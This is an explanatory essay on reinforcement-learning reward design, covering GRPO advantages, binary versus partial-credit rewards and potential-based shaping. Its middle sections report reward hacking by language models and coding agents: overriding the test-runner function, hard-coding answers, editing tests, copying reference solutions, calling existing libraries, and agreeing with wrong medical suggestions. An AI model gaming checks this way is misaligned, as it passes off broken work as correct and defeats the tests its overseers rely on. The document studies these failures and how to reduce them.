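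In their example, a failure gets a reward of −1 and its group averages −1.125, so its advantage is 0.125 before dividing by the standard deviation. If the baseline were 0 instead of the group average, its advantage would be −1.

This doesn't remove the preference for the least bad failure. Suppose a model gives a near miss (reward −1) half the time and a hopeless answer (reward −2) the other half. With a baseline of 0, every update makes the sampled answer less likely, but the push against the hopeless answer is twice as strong, so the near miss becomes more likely on average. The average change is the same as with a baseline of −1.5, the mean reward, because subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average policy gradient.

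Garg and colleagues tested the method by training models to judge which of two answers is correct. After training on code, the models' accuracy on code was 65.5%, compared with 67.1% for GRPO, and on mathematics it was 61.7%, compared with 60.2%. After training on mathematics, their accuracy on mathematics was 61.5%, compared with 63.0% for GRPO, and on code it was 47.2%, compared with 47.0%.

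## Whether pass/fail rewards reduce hacking

DeepCoder's developers gave no partial credit, at least partly because they expected a model to exploit it. A trick that gets a wrong program past every test earns the full reward whether the reward is binary or graded, but a graded reward also gives something for tricks that pass only some of the tests. A binary reward therefore leaves fewer tricks to exploit. However, the remaining tricks are the ones that earn the most reward, and removing the others reduces hacking only if the model would have found them during training.

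### Exploits that pass every test

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a programming environment with a deliberate loophole. Their model, Qwen3-4B, could solve about 20% of the training problems at the start. Each prompt named the function that would run the tests. If the model's program defined a function with the same name, that function ran instead, so the program in effect graded its own work. The reward was 3 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, plus 0.5 for valid code, so an exploit received the same reward as a correct solution.

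Before training, the model essentially never used the loophole. The researchers trained it ten times with GRPO, changing the order of the problems each time, and exploits eventually outnumbered correct solutions in every run. Some of the model's replacement tests checked nothing, while others checked only the worked examples in the problem statement or counted the program's own wrong answers as correct.

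Wong and colleagues planted this loophole, but developers also leave loopholes by accident. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early training run in which agents found copies of the reference solutions in their working environment. On one set of coding tasks, they exploited these copies in 12.33% of all attempts but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a positive reward, which are the ones training reinforces. The developers removed the copies and protected the test files, which helps whether rewards are pass/fail or graded.

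Fully trained coding agents also exploit tests. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three agents hard programming puzzles in a folder where they could read and edit the tests. An honest solution could pass the tests on 145 of the puzzles. The other nine were ambiguous, because their tests accepted only one of several valid answers or contradicted the problem statement.

| Agent | Clear puzzles: hard-coded answers or altered tests | Clear puzzles: heuristic solution | Ambiguous puzzles: hard-coded answers |
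|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 0.7% | 0.7% | 4 of 9 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | 2.1% | 20.7% | 3 of 9 |
| Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) | 0.7% | 0% | 2 of 9 |

A heuristic solution might solve small inputs correctly and print 0 for large ones because 0 is usually right. Gabor and colleagues call this misaligned behaviour but not clear reward hacking, since it may be an honest best effort. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every test, including some the researchers had hidden from the agent.

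When Claude Code hard-coded answers to clear puzzles, it usually covered only a few tests and failed the rest. All-or-nothing scoring would have given these solutions no reward. But the experiment didn't train the agents, so it can't show whether such scoring would have discouraged hard-coding.

On larger projects, passing the visible tests is even weaker evidence that a program works. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and hidden tests checked the same features in combination. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but often far fewer of the hidden ones. The 90th-percentile gap between the visible and hidden pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program.

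One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, though part of it comes from features that don't work together. Either way, a pass/fail reward based on the visible tests would probably have rewarded many of these programs.

### The same loophole under both rewards

In the most direct test of whether a binary reward is safer, Wong and colleagues also trained their model with the pass rate instead of the binary reward, leaving the loophole open. The model took slightly longer to start exploiting the loophole regularly with the pass rate, but the delay wasn't statistically significant, and the final amount of hacking was almost the same.

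The model discovered the loophole about equally early under both rewards, but the time from the first exploit to widespread use differed. The first 50 exploits had a lower average advantage under the pass rate, which Wong and colleagues attribute to the higher average reward of the other attempts.

A group of four attempts shows how this can happen. Suppose one attempt uses the loophole and the other three are honest failures that pass seven, four and one of the ten tests:

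| Attempt | Binary reward | GRPO advantage | Pass rate | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 1 | 1.73 | 1 | 1.34 |
| Honest, seven tests | 0 | −0.58 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| Honest, four tests | 0 | −0.58 | 0.4 | −0.45 |
| Honest, one test | 0 | −0.58 | 0.1 | −1.34 |

Rewarding the pass rate weakens the push towards the exploit and adds a push towards the best honest attempt. Under GRPO, this happens only if the honest failures have different pass rates. If all three honest attempts passed five tests, the exploit would still have an advantage of 1.73, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect of the higher average.

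The pass rate also caused a problem that the binary reward didn't. In two runs, one of them without the loophole, the model's responses suddenly grew until they all hit the length limit. Wong and colleagues suggest that in some groups a long, broken response got a higher advantage than some partly correct programs, so training made such responses more likely.

This comparison gives little evidence about exploits that exist only under a graded reward, because an exploit that earned full marks was available throughout. Two other environments in the same work used graded rewards and had no exploit that earned full marks. In one, the model wrote short biographies and earned points for detail, accuracy and quality. It learned to add many invented facts, gaining more for detail than it lost for inaccuracy.

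In the other, the model answered medical questions, and each prompt ended with the patient's suggested answer, which was right half the time. Agreeing with a doctor's reference answer earned 1, and agreeing with a wrong suggestion earned 0.5. The model learned to agree with wrong suggestions, although correct answers would have earned twice as much.

Partial credit may not be the only cause, because a binary reward would also have encouraged agreement, though less strongly. If every agreement counts, a model that always agrees with the patient averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Without partial credit it would still average 0.5, more than the model could earn from its own knowledge at the start, when it answered about 25% of the questions correctly.

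### A hidden bonus for one word

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a report from a company that hosts model training, looks at how the scoring of the main task affects an exploit that stays the same. A model with 1 billion parameters wrote short texts that had to meet a list of requirements, such as having exactly five sentences and no commas. The model also earned a bonus, which the prompt never mentioned, for using the word "silver". With w as the weight of the bonus,

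reward = (1 − w) × visible score + w × bonus,

where the bonus was 1 if the word appeared and 0 otherwise. Prime Intellect kept the prompt and the bonus the same and changed only how the visible score was computed.

| Visible score | How it behaved in training | Steps until half the texts used the word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for passing all the checks, 0 otherwise | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| The easiest check only | 1 from the start | 47 |
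| 1 for passing any check, 0 otherwise | 1 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all the checks | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The first three scores are binary, and the model adopted the word sooner with each of them than with either average. Prime Intellect's explanation is that the visible task and the bonus compete to influence the update. If the visible score is out of reach or already at its maximum, it is the same for every attempt, so only the bonus distinguishes them. If the model can still improve the visible score, training can also reinforce attempts that score higher on the visible task.

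Suppose w is 0.1 and one of four attempts contains the word. If every visible score is 0, the total rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO then gives the attempt with the word an advantage of 1.73, the same as if it were the only full success. If the visible scores are instead 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the third attempt contains the word, the bonus raises that attempt's advantage from −0.45 to 0.30, an increase of only 0.75.

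This competition comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Under RLOO, the bonus adds 0.1 to the attempt's advantage regardless of how much the visible scores vary. So Prime Intellect's account fits methods like GRPO better than it fits reinforcement learning in general.

In a further test, Prime Intellect made the visible score harder to raise by adding a rule against the letter "v", which any text containing "silver" would break. The rule encouraged the use of "silver", apparently because many other words also contain a "v" and the visible score soon stopped rising.

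Prime Intellect gives one figure for each setting and doesn't report repeated runs. Another run, which seems to have used the same setting as the 58-step one, took off at step 64, so gaps of a few steps may be noise. The explanation also doesn't account for the order of the two averages. The score over all the checks rose further than the score over seven, yet the model took up the word sooner.

A model could also collect the bonus whatever its visible score, and changing the visible score didn't create or remove ways to earn it. The experiment can show how scoring affects a model's tendency to use an existing exploit, but not how often partial credit creates new ones. It also doesn't establish that larger models on harder tasks behave the same way.

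### When honest attempts rarely succeed

Wong and colleagues provide better evidence that unreachable rewards encourage hacking. They kept the binary reward and the loophole but replaced some of the training problems with easier ones, so that the model could solve 49% of the problems at the start instead of 20%. Exploits then took over in 60% of runs instead of 100%, and about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the runs on easier problems made almost no difference, so the easier problems did more than delay the hacking.

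The GRPO formula helps explain this. If an exploit is the only rewarded attempt in a group of 16, its advantage is √15, or 3.87. The advantage falls to 1.73 if three honest attempts also succeed, and to 1.00 if seven do. Honest successes raise the group's average and get the same advantage as the exploit, so training reinforces them too.

*Kevin* (2025) gives a similar explanation for hacking that nobody planted. The project trained language models to write kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics chips. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied or called the existing implementation instead of writing its own. When the model couldn't write a correct kernel, these copies were probably the only attempts with a positive reward. The researchers switched to a more capable 32-billion-parameter model, which hacked more subtly, rewriting only the easy operations and leaving the slow ones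 to the existing library. They then gave a reward of 0 to any answer that used the library's operations.

Partial credit could reduce hacking in such cases by letting the model learn from honest failures. But in a direct comparison, Wong and colleagues found little benefit from the pass rate, whereas easier problems helped. One possible reason is that the pass rate is an unreliable guide to which failures are close to correct, as earlier pass-rate experiments found. Another is that an honest failure always earns less than the exploit, while an honest success earns as much.

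### A study of dense and sparse rewards

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, report that dense rewards led to 18.7% less hacking than sparse ones. This is evidence against the claim that sparse, all-or-nothing rewards are safer, but it is weaker than it first appears. Although the work covers 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots, the researchers varied reward density only in a separate experiment with five custom environments.

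That experiment compared dense with sparse rewards, close with loose alignment between the reward and the true objective, and simple with complex reward functions. It tested all eight combinations in five environments with 15 random seeds, for a total of 600 runs. Close alignment had the largest effect, reducing hacking by 31.2%, while complex rewards increased it by 9.4%.

The main difficulty is how Shihab and colleagues decided what counted as hacking. In the 15-environment study, experts labelled 2,156 episodes. For the other 13,091, an episode counted as hacking if at least three of six automatic detectors flagged it. The researchers acknowledge that this is circular and call the results for those episodes exploratory. The density experiment seems to rely on the same detectors.

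Several of these detectors use reward statistics that are directly affected by how dense the reward is. One detector for tampering uses the reward's variance and counts sudden changes of more than three standard deviations. In an honest 100-step attempt that earns 1 on the last step and 0 before that, the rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the final reward is a jump of ten standard deviations. Another detector checks for a falling correlation between the proxy and true rewards over 50 steps, but the correlation is undefined when either reward is 0 throughout. Some of the 18.7% could therefore come from the detectors rather than the agents' behaviour.

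Density is also a separate choice from grading, so the result doesn't tell a designer whether to reward the fraction of tests passed.

### The number of exploits and the pull towards them

A claim that one reward is safer than another can refer to its exploitation surface or to how often a trained model actually hacks. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, separate the two for pass/fail verifiers. A fixed verifier accepts a fixed set of wrong answers. The hacked share q is the fraction of the model's accepted answers that are wrong, and it changes during training. If the verifier accepts every correct answer and accepts a fraction p of all answers, then

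chance of a correct answer = p × (1 − q).

Suppose training raises p, the chance that an answer passes the verifier, from 0.4 to 0.6, and q, the share of passing answers that are wrong, from 0.1 to 0.5. The average binary reward rises by half, but the chance of a correct answer falls from 0.36 to 0.30, even though the verifier has no more loopholes than before.

Moya and colleagues derive a condition for q to grow. In the simplest case, a single task has one correct output and one exploit, each with its own logit. The logit rule from Shang and colleagues' analysis then implies that the log of the odds of the exploit against the correct output changes at the rate

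(1 − p) × (probability of the exploit − probability of the correct output).

The exploit gains probability relative to the correct output only if it is already the more common of the two. In a language model, however, outputs share features, so training on one also changes the probability of others. A rare exploit can then gain probability relative to correct answers if the update that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours the exploit.

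A reward can have many exploits and still produce little hacking. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the AI research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The group tried many versions of reinforcement learning, mostly on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Yet a smaller Qwen 3 model learned to exploit Wong and colleagues' single loophole in every run on the standard problems.

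One likely reason for the difference is that the single loophole worked on every problem, so each use made the next more likely, while each exploit in EleutherAI's collection worked on only some problems. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models are also slow to generalize hacking from one problem to another. After training on examples of 13 kinds of exploit, a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family used new kinds about 25% of the time without being asked, while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model did so less than 5% of the time.

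Exploits that a model rarely produces before training also take longer to learn, but the model can still learn them. In a separate test, Prime Intellect asked for a story about an ancient forest and rewarded one hidden word at a time. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.81% of stories at the start and reached half of them in 11 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps, while "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% by step 100.

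Partial credit gives a model more ways to exploit the reward, but its effect on the share of hacked outputs depends on which behaviour is easiest to reinforce. If a model can already exploit the tests for full marks, credit for honest failures may slow the spread of that exploit. But when partial credit is easier to earn by faking a solution than by attempting one, as with the programs in *Agnostics* that ran but ignored the problem, it creates a hack that a binary reward wouldn't have rewarded.

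A designer can't measure the hacked share from pass/fail verdicts alone. Moya and colleagues prove that the training record looks the same whether or not the accepted answers are correct, so finding the wrong ones requires a separate check. Wong and colleagues could count exploits because they also ran the original tests, which the model's program couldn't replace.

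## Potential-based shaping and why it preserves the best policy

The forms of partial credit described so far can change which policy is best. Potential-based shaping rewards progress at every step without doing so. Its theory explains why agents in several early experiments collected rewards for progress without making any.

### Rewards for going round in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides.

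The bicycle moves closer to the goal for half of each circle and further away for the other half. If the reward is proportional to the distance gained, the agent is rewarded for 40 metres of progress on each lap with a radius of 20 metres, even though the bicycle ends where it began.

Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, says the football-playing agent from the opening section "vibrates" against the ball. The agent is rewarded for each touch and receives no penalty for losing contact, so it can keep collecting reward by repeatedly touching the ball and moving away. The boat in CoastRunners earned its points the same way by circling a lagoon.

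Klassen's slides reduce the bicycle problem to four positions in a row, followed by a goal. Each move between positions has a reward of −1, the move from the fourth position to the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. If a designer adds 3 to the reward for each forward move between positions, stepping forward and then back gives a total reward of (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1, so the agent always gains by repeating this detour once more before heading for the goal. In the original task, the same detour gives a total reward of −2.

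Subtracting 3 from the reward for each move back fixes the problem. The detour then lowers the agent's total reward by 2 again. An agent that starts at the first position collects a total of 9 from the shaping on its way to the goal, however often it doubles back. This is equivalent to assigning the values 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the four positions and 9 to the goal, then adding the change in value to the reward at every move.

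### The theorem and its proof

A potential Φ assigns a number to each state. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that adding a reward of this form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for any environment and task reward. It also proved a converse, that no other added reward does this in every environment.

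The first half of the theorem follows from adding up the shaping rewards. For an attempt that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted sum is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, multiplied by the same power of γ, so it cancels. Over T steps the sum is

γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state).

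If attempts never end, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, then the term for the last state shrinks to 0 as T grows. This leaves only −Φ(first state), which the policy can't affect because it has no influence on where an attempt starts. Shaping therefore changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and preserves the whole ranking of policies, including which is best. The shaped reward is thus equivalent to the original in the sense used earlier for proxies. Attempts that do end need a condition on their final potential for this to hold, which the next section covers.

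*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) develops an analogy between potential-based shaping and potential energy in physics. A walker on a hill gains the same net height by any path between the same two points, and gains none by returning to the start.

With discounting, a loop of L steps that starts and ends in state s has a shaping total of (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s), which is a small gain if Φ(s) is negative. For example, the gain is 0.059 when Φ(s) = −1, γ = 0.99 and L = 6. But the loop also delays all the later shaping rewards, which total −Φ(s) = 1 if the agent skips the loop and 0.99⁶ = 0.941 if it takes it. Taking the loop therefore gives a shaping total of 0.059 + 0.941 = 1, the same as skipping it.

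The effect on individual choices is just as simple. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. With shaping it becomes

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

All the actions available in a state lose the same amount, so the best one stays the best and the differences between them don't change. Klassen gives a proof that starts from the equation for the action values of an optimal policy:

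Q(s, a) = average of [R + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where R is the task's reward, the average is over possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the brackets, gives

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = average of [R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the same equation for the shaped task, with Q − Φ in place of Q. Since the equation has only one solution, Q − Φ must be the shaped task's action values. The identity also holds for suboptimal policies, so a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is nearly optimal without it.

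### Breaking and repairing a test

For the coding agent, a natural potential is the fraction of tests that the current program passes. Let γ be 1, and suppose the program passes seven of the ten tests. The agent breaks one of them and then repairs it:

| Edit | Tests passed | 0.1 for each newly passing test | Change in potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break a test | 7 → 6 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Repair it | 6 → 7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
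| Total | | 0.1 | 0 |

If the designer rewards newly passing tests, ten of these loops give the agent as much reward as solving the task, which is worth 1, but leave the program no better than before. The agent can also get 0.1 from a single edit that fixes one test and breaks another. Rewarding the change in potential gives a total of zero in both cases.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) gives a general formula for a bonus that rewards increases in the potential and ignores decreases. Going round a loop once earns half the sum of the absolute changes in potential, so the bonus is positive for any loop along which the potential varies. In the example, it is (0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1.

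A designer could instead reward each test only the first time it passes. According to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a one-time bonus stops the agent from collecting repeatedly but can still change which attempts it prefers. Suppose the original program passes no tests, each test adds 0.1 the first time it passes, and full success adds 1. Style A from the earlier example, which always passes eight tests, earns 0.8. Style B, which passes all ten tests 30% of the time and two otherwise, averages 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.74. The agent again prefers the style that never succeeds. It could also collect all ten bonuses by writing one program that passes the first five tests and then replacing it with one that passes the other five. Potential-based shaping prevents these distortions too, if it meets the condition on how attempts end.

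Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tested a one-sided bonus in training. Their agent had to cross a 9-by-9 grid divided by a line with a single gap. In one task the line was a wall, and in the other it was lava, which ended the attempt. The agent saw only the cells near it. The researchers trained it with PPO, using ten runs for each reward in each task:

| Added reward | Success, wall | Success, lava |
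|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76% |
| Pays for approaching the goal, ignores moving away | 0% | 0% |
| Potential-based, straight-line distance to the goal | 97% | 61% |
| Potential-based, shortest path to the goal | 98% | 93% |

None of the 20 runs with the one-sided bonus learned either task. In tests, the trained agents moved in loops in almost every attempt. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including turns, and repeating this forever is worth up to 2.0, which is comparable to the reward for reaching the goal. The potential-based reward in the third row uses the same straight-line distance, so the failure came from the form of the bonus, not the measure of progress.

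### When another bonus is safe

*Robusta* (2021) restates the second half of the theorem precisely. If a shaping reward is not potential-based, there is at least one combination of environment and task reward for which no policy that is optimal with shaping is optimal without it. The same bonus may still do no harm in a particular task.

Klassen's row of positions shows the difference. Suppose a designer adds 1.5 for each move forward between positions and subtracts nothing for moving back. Stepping forward and back then earns −1 + 1.5 − 1 = −0.5, so detours lose reward and the best policy is still to go straight to the goal. If the penalty per move were 0.5 instead of 1, the same detour would earn −0.5 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the agent would do better to keep repeating it. Whether the same bonus is safe therefore depends on the penalty for moving.

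Here is roughly why such a task always exists. Jenner and colleagues prove that when all routes from each state give equal bonus totals, the bonus comes from a potential. So if a bonus is not potential-based, two routes from some state must give different totals, say 0.5 and 0.3. Now take an environment where the agent can choose between these routes, and a task reward that makes the second better by 0.1. Adding the bonus makes the first route better by 0.1, which reverses the choice.

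The original proof allows any environment, including one in which an agent on a grid can jump from one corner to another. A designer usually knows more. For instance, they may know that the agent can move only between neighbouring cells and be unsure only where the walls are. Jenner and colleagues show that even with this knowledge, potential-based shaping is often still the only added reward that is safe in every environment consistent with the known moves. This holds as long as different actions can lead to the different possible next states. Their proof covers attempts that never end, with γ below 1.

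For a single, fully known environment, many more changes are safe. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe all of them. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as the original reward if and only if there is a function Ψ that assigns a number to each state such that

average of [R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

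for every state s and action a, with equality exactly when a was optimal under the original reward. Ψ is the value of each state under the new reward when the agent acts optimally. The condition says that the originally optimal actions achieve this value and that all other actions fall short of it. They can fall short by any amount.

Suppose the coding agent makes a single choice between rewriting the faulty part of a program, worth 0.3 on average, and patching it, worth 0. A reward of 0.5 for rewriting and 0.49 for patching satisfies the condition with Ψ = 0.5. Potential-based shaping can't produce this reward, because it keeps the gap between the two actions at 0.3.

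To check the wider condition, a designer has to know which actions are optimal, and a designer who already knows that has little need for reinforcement learning. Potential-based shaping is safe without that knowledge. The wider condition also protects only the optimal policies. A difference of 0.01 between a good action and a bad one may have little effect on an agent that hasn't finished learning. Skalse and colleagues suggest that designers may want to preserve the whole ranking of policies if their training method might not find the best one.

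Some safe changes to the reward also stop being safe when the environment changes. If an edit fixes a bug half the time, rewarding a fix with 1 and a failure with 0 gives the same average as rewarding both with 0.5, so swapping one scheme for the other doesn't affect the best policy. If the edit later works 80% of the time, the averages are 0.8 and 0.5, and the best policy may differ. Potential-based shaping and multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant are safe in every environment.

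### Where the help comes from

If shaping leaves the best policy and the gaps between actions unchanged, it is not obvious why it should help an agent learn. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gives an answer for Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimated action values. After each step, the learner adjusts one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)).

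Here r is the reward the agent received and α is the learning rate. The expression in brackets is the error in the old estimate, based on what happened next.

Wiewiora compares two learners. One receives shaping rewards, and its table starts with some set of estimates. The other receives no shaping, but each of its initial estimates is higher by Φ(s). Suppose they go through the same experience. The shaped learner's error is

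r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

The unshaped learner has an extra Φ(s′) in its estimates for the next state and an extra Φ(s) in its estimate for the current one, so its error is

r + γ max (Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)) − (Q(s, a) + Φ(s)).

These are equal, so both learners make the same adjustment and their tables continue to differ by exactly Φ(s). This difference is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect any method of choosing actions that depends only on how the estimates in that state compare. Most common methods work this way, including always taking the action with the highest estimate, or taking it except for occasional random choices. With these methods, the two learners behave identically throughout training.

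In the coding example, suppose all the shaped learner's estimates start at 0 and its first edit raises the number of passing tests from six to seven. It gets a reward of 0.1, which is also its error. The unshaped learner gets no reward for the same edit, but its estimates started at 0.6 for programs that pass six tests and 0.7 for programs that pass seven, so its error is also 0.1.

Potential-based shaping therefore helps by giving the agent a better initial guess about which states are valuable. The agent corrects this guess as it gathers experience, so a wrong potential can't do lasting harm if the agent tries every action in every state often enough. Other kinds of bonus, if wrong, can do lasting harm even then.

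The best potential is the true value of each state under an optimal policy. Every state in the shaped task then has a value of 0, as does the best action, and every worse action has a negative value. The agent therefore only has to look one step ahead. In practice, a designer can only approximate these values. Parr's example is a cart that has to balance a pole, where the only reward is a penalty for letting it fall. Until the agent has learned which positions lead to a fall, it can't tell a steady pole from a tilting one. If the potential is minus the angle of the pole, the agent quickly learns that tilting is bad.

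Ng and colleagues tested potentials of this sort on a grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each move cost 1, with no discounting, and went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. An agent that always heads for the goal might expect to make about 0.8 cells of progress per move, so the researchers used

Φ₀ = −(number of cells to the goal, counted along rows and columns) / 0.8.

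On a 10-by-10 grid, this potential is −22.5 at the start. They also tried half of it, a guess that is wrong by a factor of two.

In a harder version, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. If t is an estimate of the number of moves for the whole trip and n is the number of flags collected so far, the potential was

Φ₀ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5.

The trip has five stages, and the 0.5 comes from assuming that the agent is halfway through the current one. If t is 40, the estimate is 36 remaining moves at the start and 20 after two flags. This potential doesn't depend on the agent's position between flags, much as a pass rate doesn't include work on a test that still fails. Ng and colleagues also tried a more carefully tuned estimate. They report that potentials based on distance and on subgoals can substantially reduce learning time.

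Wiewiora's result helps explain why. In these tasks every true value is negative. If a learner's estimates all start at 0, any untried move has a higher estimate than the ones it has tried, so the learner explores much of the grid before settling on a route. Starting near the true values avoids much of this search.

A potential can slow learning badly if it makes the agent's initial value estimates too low, even though it leaves the best policy unchanged. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that when estimates start below the true values, the time an agent needs to reach the goal even once may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. When estimates start too high and the environment has no randomness, that time grows only polynomially.

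Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments show how much the choice of potential matters. In the lava task, most of the unshaped agent's failures after early training came from not finding the gap. A potential based on straight-line distance doesn't account for the lava and can lead the agent away from the gap, and it gave no detectable improvement over no shaping. A potential based on shortest-path distance leads the agent through the gap, and agents trained with it learned faster.

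Even that potential did worse than no shaping in one setting. When the researchers reduced the agent's view from 7-by-7 cells to 5-by-5, three of the ten shortest-path runs on the wall task never learned, while all ten unshaped runs did. The researchers did not find the cause, but they raise one untested possibility involving PPO's second network. With shaping, the average return this network has to estimate falls by Φ(s), and it may not be able to learn this if its input doesn't show where in the grid the agent is.

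If the network learns it exactly, the shaping cancels out of every update. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show this with the same algebra Wiewiora used. In PPO, too, potential-based shaping can speed up learning only while the estimates are still wrong.

In GRPO and RLOO, all the attempts in a group start from the same state. If they also end at the same potential, shaping adds the same amount to each attempt's undiscounted return, and subtracting the baseline removes it. So when every attempt in a group fails, potential-based shaping gives the model nothing to learn from if it is applied only through the total return. It can make a difference only if the training method assigns credit to individual steps.

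## Episode endings and other conditions of the guarantee

The proof in the previous section does not settle what potential to give the state where an attempt ends. An agent often has a lot of influence over which state that is, so if the state's potential is nonzero, shaping can reward the agent for stopping there.

### The potential of the last state

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that the leftover term, γᴺΦ(last state) for an attempt with N steps, can change which policy is best.

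Suppose the coding agent's potential is the fraction of tests its program passes, γ is 1, and the original program passes none. If the agent stops with eight of the ten tests passing, it fails the task but keeps 0.8 in shaping rewards. Style A then averages 0.8 and style B 0.74, as they did with one-time bonuses in the previous section, so the agent again earns more reward with the style that never succeeds.

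In Grześ's example, an agent chooses between two exits. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. From a state with a potential of 0, the shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ. The agent therefore prefers the exit with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

The remedy is to set the potential to 0 wherever an attempt ends. Submitting the program then costs the agent its current potential:

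| Tests passed at submission | Shaping while editing | Shaping on submission | Task reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Style A now averages 0 and style B averages 0.3, the same as under the binary reward.

Dropping the shaping reward for the last step, as Grześ had proposed in an earlier thesis, isn't enough, because the agent would keep the 0.8 it had already collected. Ng and colleagues' original theorem left shaping rewards undefined for actions taken in a goal state. But the agent takes no actions there, because attempts end at the goal, and this rule doesn't set the goal's potential, which still affects the shaping reward for the step that reaches it.

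With γ = 1, the potential of the final states can be any constant, not just 0, as long as it is the same for all of them. With γ below 1, a constant C adds γᴺC to the return of an N-step attempt, which favours short attempts if C is positive and long ones if C is negative.

The rule also applies when a time limit cuts an attempt off. If training stops the coding agent after 100 edits, the potential must be 0 at that point, even though the same program keeps its usual potential in attempts that continue.

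Tasks with several agents have the same problem. Grześ describes a game that two agents play for two moves, with a final reward of 10, 9 or −10. In the original game, the −10 outcome isn't a Nash equilibrium, meaning an outcome where neither agent can gain by changing its own behaviour alone. Giving that outcome a large enough potential makes it one.

### An advance that the agent repays

If the final potential is 0, γ is 1 and the task itself gives no reward for failure, every failed attempt from the same start has the same total reward. With γ below 1, the discounted totals are equal instead. The agent still receives 0.1 when it fixes a test, but it loses all its partial credit when it submits.

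Partial credit can help only because the matching deduction comes later. Suppose a Q-learning agent's estimates all start at 0. When the agent first makes a failing test pass, it receives 0.1 immediately and raises its estimate for that edit. The deduction lowers its estimate for submitting a program that fails, but affects the estimates for earlier edits only after further attempts. Until then the agent prefers edits that make tests pass, and these may lead it to a full solution.

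A method that learns only from the total return gets no such help, as the previous section noted for GRPO and RLOO.

In *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) see this as a reason not to set the final potential to 0. They argue that if it is 0, an agent that hasn't yet found the goal has no lasting way to tell an attempt that ended nearby from one that ended far away. They tested this on a grid divided into eight rooms, with a potential that came from solving a simplified map in which each region was a single state. Two agents used the same potential, but only one had its final potential set to 0. The other learned noticeably faster.

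Keeping it also gives up the guarantee, so Cipollone and colleagues use two learners. One chooses the actions and learns from the shaped reward. The other learns from the same experience but uses only the task's own reward, and it supplies the final policy. As long as the first learner always has some chance of trying every action, the second converges to the best policy for the original task.

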